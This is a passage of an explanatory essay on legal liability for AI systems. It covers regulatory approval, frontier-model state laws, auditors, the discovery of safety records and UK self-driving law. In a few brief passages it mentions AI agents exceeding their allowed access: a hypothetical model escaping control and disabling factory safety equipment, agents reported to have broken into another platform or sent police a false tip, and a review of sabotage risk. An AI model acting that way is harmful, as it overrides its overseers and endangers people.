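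Under section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard. The standard must govern the risk that caused the injury, so a rule about data security would not help the stroke system's developer. The claimant can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

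Immunity is rarer, and the main American example concerns medical devices.

### Approval and clearance of American medical devices

Injury claims in the United States mostly arise under state law, which federal law can override (pre-emption). A 1976 federal Act bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. How far this protects a manufacturer depends on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the device onto the market.

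The FDA requires full approval for the riskiest medical devices and examines the evidence of safety and effectiveness itself. It can clear most others by finding them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In the 1990s, full approval took the agency about 1,200 hours per application, and clearance took about 20.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr's claims to proceed after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker by comparing it with older models but had not required any particular design, so a jury could find the design defective without contradicting a federal requirement.

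In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law barred Charles Riegel's claims about the design and labelling of a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had full FDA approval, so the manufacturer had to sell it as approved, and a verdict that it should have been safer would have added a state requirement to the federal ones. Patients can still sue if the state duty matches a federal one, for example when a manufacturer departs from the approved specification.

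Justice Scalia's majority opinion argued that jurors see the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. That worry is reasonable for the stroke system, because a jury would meet the patient who lost the use of her arm and none of the 60 whose strokes radiologists might have missed without it. But the argument supports immunity only if a regulator has weighed the benefits and risks. Even full approval relies on the evidence available at the time, and a weakness on blurred scans might appear only after thousands of uses. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress meant to take away injured patients' remedies.

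Most AI medical devices on the American market got there through clearance, so the stroke patient could probably pursue a design claim. Clearance is also weak evidence about this kind of risk, because two systems can have the same overall accuracy and fail on different patients. For instance, the older system might miss faint clots while the new one misses clots on blurred scans.

If the system had full approval, *Riegel* would protect its developer but not a careless hospital. The patient might recover damages from the hospital for failing to use a second reader, but she might recover nothing if the hospital had taken reasonable care.

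### Conformity and standards under the EU AI Act

A developer will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system in the European Union. This is a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the developer does the check itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Software that reads medical scans usually needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

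The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards should supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

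The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In October 2025 they opened their first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, and adopted a faster procedure to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties, since developers would otherwise have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail.

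Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but only following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance.

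#### Why conformity is not a defence to damages

The presumption of conformity concerns whether the system meets the Act's requirements, which is what a regulator has to decide. A court hearing a damages claim has to decide whether the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or whether somebody was careless. If a harmonised standard only required developers to measure and declare overall accuracy, the stroke system could satisfy the regulator and still be defective because of how it handles blurred scans.

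The EU's new product liability law protects a manufacturer if legal requirements caused the defect. This defence is narrow because the developer would have to show that the law left it no safer way to build the system, and it cannot show that by pointing to a voluntary standard. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, but following every rule creates no presumption that the product was safe. This difference makes sense if the rules set only a minimum.

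### The state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 came first (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely follow it.

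Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With every new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

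| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
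| Private lawsuits over violations | No express rule, but only the attorney general can seek penalties | The Act creates no right to sue | The Act creates no right to sue |
| Existing rights and remedies | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

California's law lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but that right does not help an injured member of the public.

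All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer of the stroke system would owe nothing under these laws for an ordinary missed stroke, even if the system used a frontier model.

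Suppose instead that a developer loses control of a frontier model, which shuts down a factory's safety equipment and injures a worker. The developer must report the incident, and if it violated its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The worker gets none of that money and cannot sue for the violation itself. He can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and might use the violation as evidence of carelessness. If the developer followed its framework, it could cite that as evidence of care, but none of the three laws makes compliance a defence.

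A framework that binds the company that wrote it also gives that company a reason to promise little. A company that promises to test every model for 1,000 hours risks a penalty if it stops at 900, while one that promises "appropriate testing" does not. New York's law leaves less room for vague promises because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

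New York reached this position through negotiation. The governor objected that the first version lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard.

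*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends using disclosure to gather evidence for later policy, because legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work. It adds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and check what companies report. Without that capacity, the state has few ways to find out whether companies' disclosures are accurate.

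### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. Illinois's safe harbour lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's rules, provided that Illinois has designated the standard as equivalent, including on audits. This would protect the developer from state penalties for using different procedures, but it would not affect an injured person's claim.

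#### Immunity in return for disclosure

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, U.S. Senate bill *S. 2081* (2025), would go much further by making developers immune from civil liability for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a specification and a model card describing the system's training data, performance and limitations. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct.

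Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, argues that current liability rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), she wants professionals to know what a tool can do and to remain responsible for their decisions. Her argument has some force when the professional can act on the disclosure. For example, if a hospital knows the stroke system often fails on blurred scans, it can arrange second readings.

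But the bill does not require the product to reach any level of safety. Suppose the developer could spend $100,000 a year to make the system refer blurred scans to a radiologist, preventing five missed strokes. At $75,000 of expected harm per miss, the change would prevent $375,000 of harm. The developer could publish the weakness, leave it unfixed and keep its immunity unless a court considered this reckless. If the developer kept its immunity and the radiologist had taken reasonable care, nobody would compensate a patient whose stroke was missed.

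The rule on updates has a similar gap. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a new and material way for its product to fail. If it discovered the fault on 1 March and a patient was injured on 20 March, the missing warning would not remove the developer's immunity. The developer would lose immunity only for harm that occurred after the deadline and resulted from its failure to update.

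#### Private certifiers

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Early versions would have protected certified developers against claims for personal injury and property damage. The certifiers could hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

Fathom, the policy group that worries about jurors judging old technical decisions, wants experts to keep updating the standard of care and to give companies clear, affordable ways to meet it. It also accepts that injured people need to be able to take their claims to court. A developer that knew which tests would count toward meeting the standard could pay for them in advance.

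The main danger is that developers would choose lenient certifiers. Suppose a certificate spares a developer $10 million a year in expected claims. One certifier requires $3 million of extra testing and another does not, but their certificates give the same protection. The developer has a financial reason to choose the second certifier, which gives the first a reason to relax its standard. The state could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, but it would first need to notice that the standard was too low, ideally before an accident.

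A presumption like the one in Texas would be a better reward for certification than immunity. The developer would still benefit from the certificate, but a claimant could defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the developer had hidden test results from the certifier. But she would need access to those results, and experts to interpret them.

### What auditors examine

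Earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside audits. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists an audit section in a draft of the California bill, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law omits the requirement. Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

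The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has published an adequate framework, followed it and maintained internal controls. This is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. A company could write a weak framework, follow it and receive a favourable report. In court, the report would be good evidence that the company followed its framework, but a claimant could still argue that a careful company would have adopted a stronger one.

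An audit also has the same statistical limits as any other test. If an auditor checks a random 60 of a company's 2,000 safety decisions and finds no breach, then by the rule of three the breach rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, or 100 decisions.

#### Access

Illinois developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They can require the auditor to read documents on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for the auditor to check a complicated calculation or defend the report in court years later.

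Some developers have voluntarily given evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. An embedded assessor can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a formal report, although an agreed scope may keep the assessor from seeing some of them.

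#### Independence

Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid offending the client, and the law does not require companies to change auditors. The choice of auditors may also be limited, because few organisations have the expertise and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

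Government reviewers can face pressure too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will undergo audits. Each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

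Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. In a negligence case, that contract would be weak evidence that the company took care unless the auditor had done substantial work before the accident and the company had acted on the findings.

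#### Redaction

An auditor who has read a whole document can tell readers whether the published version leaves out anything important. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Another review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and a version containing five passages that the public could not read. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so readers could see where they had to rely on its judgement.

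Anthropic currently cannot veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. In Illinois, developers must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The audit provisions entitle even the attorney general only to a redacted copy, though the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

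### When the auditor is liable

An auditor who carelessly overlooks a danger may have to compensate the people the danger injures. The Illinois law has no special rule on this, so courts would apply ordinary liability law, which treats physical injury differently from other losses.

In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo owners no duty of care, partly because shipping contracts and insurance already divided such losses. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. An English court could similarly hold that the certifier of an AI system owes a duty to a patient the system injures,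 but not to a company that loses money by relying on the certificate.

An auditor's duty also depends on what it undertook to check. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers, called notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left patients' claims for damages to national law, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

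That rule gives AI auditors an incentive to examine less evidence. An auditor who reads a developer's internal test logs and ignores a warning is easier to blame than one who never asks for the logs. Legislators could reduce this incentive by specifying records that every auditor must examine. Illinois gives auditors a right to the necessary materials but leaves them considerable discretion over which to read.

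## Safety records as evidence against the company

Suppose the stroke system's developer tests it on blurred scans and finds that it misses 22 per cent of strokes. An engineer enters the result in the hazard log and proposes that the software refer those scans to a radiologist. A manager estimates that the change would cost $3 million, writes "risk accepted" beside the entry and signs it. Safety assurance depends on records like this, because nobody can check a decision the company didn't record. Two years later a patient sues in an American court, and her lawyers obtain the log in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can get the other's documents.

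The log helps her with almost every part of her claim. The test result shows that the developer foresaw her kind of injury. The engineer's proposal describes an alternative design, and the manager's estimate gives its cost. In England, too, parties generally have to hand over documents that damage their own case, and courts applying the EU's new product liability law can order disclosure.

### Knowledge and punitive damages

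The manager's signature may also increase what the developer has to pay. American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*. In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that "conscious disregard" of probable danger could be enough to show malice, even without a wish to hurt anyone. In product cases, the defendant must have known that its conduct would probably injure people and "deliberately failed to avoid" the injuries, according to the rule quoted in *Woolstrum v. Mailloux*.

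If a developer never tested its system on blurred scans, a patient would struggle to prove that it deliberately ignored a 22 per cent miss rate on them, though failing to test may have been careless. A developer that ran the test and did not fix the weakness is much more exposed to that claim.

Courts do limit these awards. In 2003 the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should normally stay below ten times the compensation. It then sent a $290 million punitive award over a Ford Bronco rollover back to a California appeal court, which cut it to about $23.7 million in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* English courts award punitive damages only in a few kinds of case.

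### The Ford Pinto and its memo

The best-known example of safety records harming a company is the case of the Ford Pinto, a small car first sold in 1970. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles per hour. Fuel sprayed into the cabin and caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

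In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal described Ford's own crash tests of the Pinto design, in which a 21-mile-per-hour impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like the one in the case. The test results had reached the executives who approved production, and a former Ford engineer, Harley Copp, testified that they went ahead to save money. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the judgment. Its account resolves every conflict in the evidence in the claimants' favour, as appeal courts do when a losing defendant challenges a verdict.

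Most people remember a different document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed improving the car because a cost-benefit analysis put a price on human life. The figures, which Mother Jones also published, were:

benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million

In a 1991 article, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that much of the popular story about this memo was wrong. As the legal blog Overlawyered summarises his findings, the memo covered American cars in general and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, using their own value for a life, and did not compare the cost of a repair with the cost of lawsuits. The memo supports him, since its heading refers to a rollover test and the 12.5 million vehicles it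 covers include 1.5 million light trucks.

Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports his figures of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars generally. But the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. The numbers are small, and neither comparison changes the results of Ford's crash tests, which were very good evidence about Gray's car, whereas the memo would have been poor evidence.

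Even specialists have repeated the misreading. Robert MacCoun retells the story of a rejected $11 repair to each Pinto in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on research into how juries treat such analyses. Any company that compares money with injuries in writing has to expect that jurors may read it the same way.

The law also encourages that comparison. Two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court set out the state's risk-benefit test for designs in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. A manufacturer can hardly pass that test without weighing the design's risks and benefits, which is best done before anyone is hurt.

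### Whether it pays not to know

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might be tempted to avoid testing. Suppose an AI system's weakness on blurred scans will cause $10 million of injuries to patients across the United States. A test that would reveal the weakness costs $100,000, and a repair costs $3 million. Without test records, patients prove their claims one time in five. If records show that the developer knew of the weakness and did not repair it, patients succeed four times in five, and juries double the damages as punishment.

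| What the developer does | What it expects to pay |
|---|---|
| Does not test | $2 million |
| Tests and repairs | $3.1 million |
| Tests and does not repair | $16.1 million |

In this example, the developer saves $1.1 million by not testing, which costs patients $10 million. The developer comes out ahead because most patients cannot prove their claims without its records. Punitive damages are not the cause, because a developer that tested would make the repair with or without them.

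The result changes if courts treat a failure to test as negligence. If patients could win half their cases by showing that a careful developer would have tested blurred scans, not testing would cost the developer $5 million, and it would test and repair the system. English and American law both allow this argument, and English judges can also hold missing measurements against a defendant, as they did in *Keefe*. But the patient has to know which test the developer should have run, which is less likely when the weakness is obscure.

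Records can also protect a company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible AI developers. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records could significantly reduce an operator's exposure. It also describes how Japan's nuclear governance lacked a culture of thorough documentation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and serious problems persisted behind formally correct procedures.

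In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners similarly advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their controls, even though the systems may exceed them, because he thinks jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable. The argument is sound for a company that acts on what it finds, but it offers little reassurance to a company that records a hazard and does nothing, or to an engineer who cannot persuade a manager to pay for the repair.

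A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records, which is why OpenAI faced demands to keep its records after its agents broke into another company's platform in July 2026. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, an American judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company.

### Evidence on how jurors and companies respond

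In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for analysing risk. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident. In some versions, the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the injuries it would prevent. Those analyses made punitive awards more frequent, and even a sound analysis using government agencies' methods did not make them less likely. When the company had placed a higher value on a life, participants used that number as a starting point and awarded more.

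*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) describes a real case that followed the same pattern, in which a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan's door latch. The company had considered a redesign costing $100,000 for new tools and 50 cents per vehicle. The claimants' lawyers told the jury that executives had "cold-bloodedly calculated" that concealment would be cheaper. A federal appeals court later overturned the punitive award.

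These experiments are limited because participants read a short scenario rather than hearing weeks of evidence. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards also varied with how the analysis was presented at trial, so a good defence lawyer might reduce the effect. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert criticised related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, describing it in the subtitle as a failed case for change. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon, the defendant in that case, had partly funded the research.

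The experiments also measure what jurors do, not whether companies test less as a result, and there is less evidence on companies. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report, to keep material from future claimants. The interviews show that fear of discovery changed what companies wrote down, but they cannot show how many attacks this made possible.

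Disclosing errors does not always lead to more claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the drop.

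Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies spent more on product research as liability costs rose from a low level, but less once those costs became very high. Viscusi also compared American states that allow punitive damages with those that do not, and found no significant difference in accidents, chemical releases or several other risks. However, states differ in many other ways, and none of this work measured safety testing directly.

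Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers run fewer safety tests, or publish less about them, because they fear lawsuits. Predictions about AI companies therefore rest mostly on evidence from other industries and on what lawyers expect.

### AI companies' warnings and monitoring records

AI companies have publicly described the dangers of their own products in unusual detail. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect claimants' lawyers to read these warnings to juries as proof that the companies foresaw the harm. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to press for less of it. They say the likely defence is that the companies warned people often and took pains to prevent harm.

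Specific warnings are more useful as evidence than general ones. A system card that reports a particular failure and its frequency might help a patient prove that a developer knew about a problem with blurred scans, but a chief executive's remark that AI could threaten humanity does not. The hearsay rule would not keep either statement out of an American court, because it does not apply to a party's own statements when the other side uses them. A judge could still exclude the general remark as more inflammatory than useful. The developer could also cite the card in its defense as a warning, provided it reached the people who needed it, but few hospitals or parents read system cards.

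Claimants already use such material. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a Californian court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites warnings from the companies' leaders and press reports of agents acting without human control, including one that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers doubt anyone can sue over a catastrophe before it happens. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes a complaint in an individual case alleging that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite known safety risks.

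No court appears to have found an AI company liable on the basis of a system card or a public warning. The closest ruling is in *Garcia*, where the judge let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks. The judge also refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). Aiding generally requires knowledge, so what Google's staff had written about the technology could have become central evidence if the parties had not settled.

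Monitoring users can also give a company knowledge of a danger, which plaintiffs can use against it. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The province alleges that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leadership refused (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is much harder to use once an employee has flagged the account. But if a company stopped monitoring to preserve the defence, plaintiffs could argue that a careful company would have kept monitoring.

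In December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was careless. Chat records can also help a defendant. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on what it calls a "full reading" of the boy's chat history.

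### What existing protections cover

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not protect the facts in them, so a developer cannot hide a test result by copying a lawyer into the email. A related American rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose an accident report written partly to improve safety and partly to prepare for litigation, because litigation was not the dominant purpose.

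Privilege therefore gives routine safety work little protection. Even when a company can keep an analysis privileged, it generally cannot show the jury the favourable parts and withhold the rest.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits how plaintiffs can use later repairs as evidence. If a developer makes its software refer blurred scans to a radiologist after a patient's injury, the patient cannot use the change to prove that the developer was negligent or the old version defective, but she can use it to prove that the repair was feasible if the developer disputes that. The rule applies at trial but not in discovery, and most federal courts do not extend it to the internal investigation that led to the repair. It also does not cover a change made before the claimant's own injury. If the developer released its update on 10 March and a patient was injured on 20 March at a hospital still using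 the old version, she could use the update as evidence.

State rules can be narrower. California excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the exclusion does not apply to strict liability. The Raines have brought both kinds of claim against OpenAI in a California state court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that, on the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. A court would also have to decide whether announcing an improvement counts as making one.

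Federal law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover. If the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in Tempe, had gone to trial against Uber, they could not have shown jurors the Board's conclusions about the company's safety failures, but they could still have used the facts its investigators gathered, such as when the sensors detected her.

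American hospitals can also report errors to patient safety organisations under a 2005 federal law. Claimants generally cannot obtain the analysis that a hospital prepares for this purpose, but they can obtain the patient's medical records. The boundary between protected and obtainable documents is disputed. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that reports that state law required hospitals to keep did not become secret when a hospital also placed them in this system.

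### Extending the protections to AI

Supporters of incident reporting for AI often point to aviation, where pilots can report mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. A similar system could collect reports of near misses from AI developers who would otherwise keep quiet. If one company's agent nearly deleted a hospital's records, competitors could check their own agents for the same fault.

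The main objection to protecting safety records from use in lawsuits is that it deprives injured people of evidence. A record of ten near misses, though none had a victim, may be the best evidence that a developer foresaw the eleventh event, in which somebody was hurt. Secrecy about tests could hurt a patient's claim even more, because she cannot repeat a trial on 1,000 stroke cases, though she can hire an expert to reread her own scan.

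In the earlier calculation, if the law kept the test result from patients, the developer could test without increasing its liability. But its expected bill for leaving the weakness in place would fall from $16 million to $2 million. Since the repair costs $3 million, the developer would have a financial reason not to fix a danger it knew about.

A narrower rule could protect only the report. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks protects the incident reports that operators of critical infrastructure must send to the government. Claimants cannot obtain these reports or use them in court, but they can still seek the company's ordinary logs. A similar rule would suit AI incidents, because developers would have one less reason to write vague reports, and the facts of the incident would not be hidden. It would not encourage developers to run new tests, since claimants could still obtain the raw results.

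Kierans and colleagues propose rewarding companies for documentation by limiting their liability rather than keeping the records secret, using certification modelled on American nuclear law. Claimants could still use the records as evidence, though the most seriously injured might not recover all their losses. If legislators want to protect test results from disclosure, they could do so temporarily. For example, a developer might have 90 days to repair a weakness or warn every hospital that uses the system, after which patients could obtain the results.

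## Automated vehicles, where approval and liability are legislated together

Britain has legislated for self-driving cars much more fully than for hospital software. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* sets out who compensates people injured by a car that is driving itself. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers the approval of such cars, the duties of the companies responsible for them and the criminal liability of their users. Together, these Acts settle in advance several matters that a stroke patient harmed by hospital software would have to litigate.

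### Approval and continuing duties

Under the 2024 Act, the transport secretary can authorise a car for automated use only if it passes the self-driving test. The car must be able to travel autonomously, meaning that its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in. It must also travel "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Like the top claim of a safety case, the test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car that passes for dry motorways might fail for snowy villages.

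Whether an automated car is acceptably safe depends on a statement of safety principles. Ministers must write this statement with the aim that automated cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) adopts that level as the minimum. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a stricter standard, but the department thought this would be hard to define and would delay the safety benefits.

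The draft's ten principles mostly describe driving behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Under one principle, cars should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so a company could not justify more injuries to cyclists by reducing injuries to passengers.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car able to pass the test. If the car does something even once that would be an offence for a human driver, the minister can suspend the authorisation, fine the company or order it to compensate other road users, even if the fleet's overall record is good.

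A company that withholds safety information it was required to give the government commits a crime. Anyone who destroys such information to keep it from the government can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A developer with a bad test result would therefore have much more to lose by hiding it. These offences do not cover a company that never ran the test, but the Act lets ministers specify which data companies must collect.

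### The person in the driving seat

The 2024 Act defines the "user-in-charge" as someone who could take control of a self-driving car but is not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but must still be sober and hold a licence.

The car may demand that the user take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare and keep driving safely in the meantime. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. This avoids blaming people for errors they had no time to correct. The immunity would not protect someone supervising a test car, as in Uber's Tempe crash, because a car that needs supervision is not travelling autonomously.

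The immunity covers only criminal offences. Compensation is a matter for the 2018 Act.

### The insurer's duty to pay first

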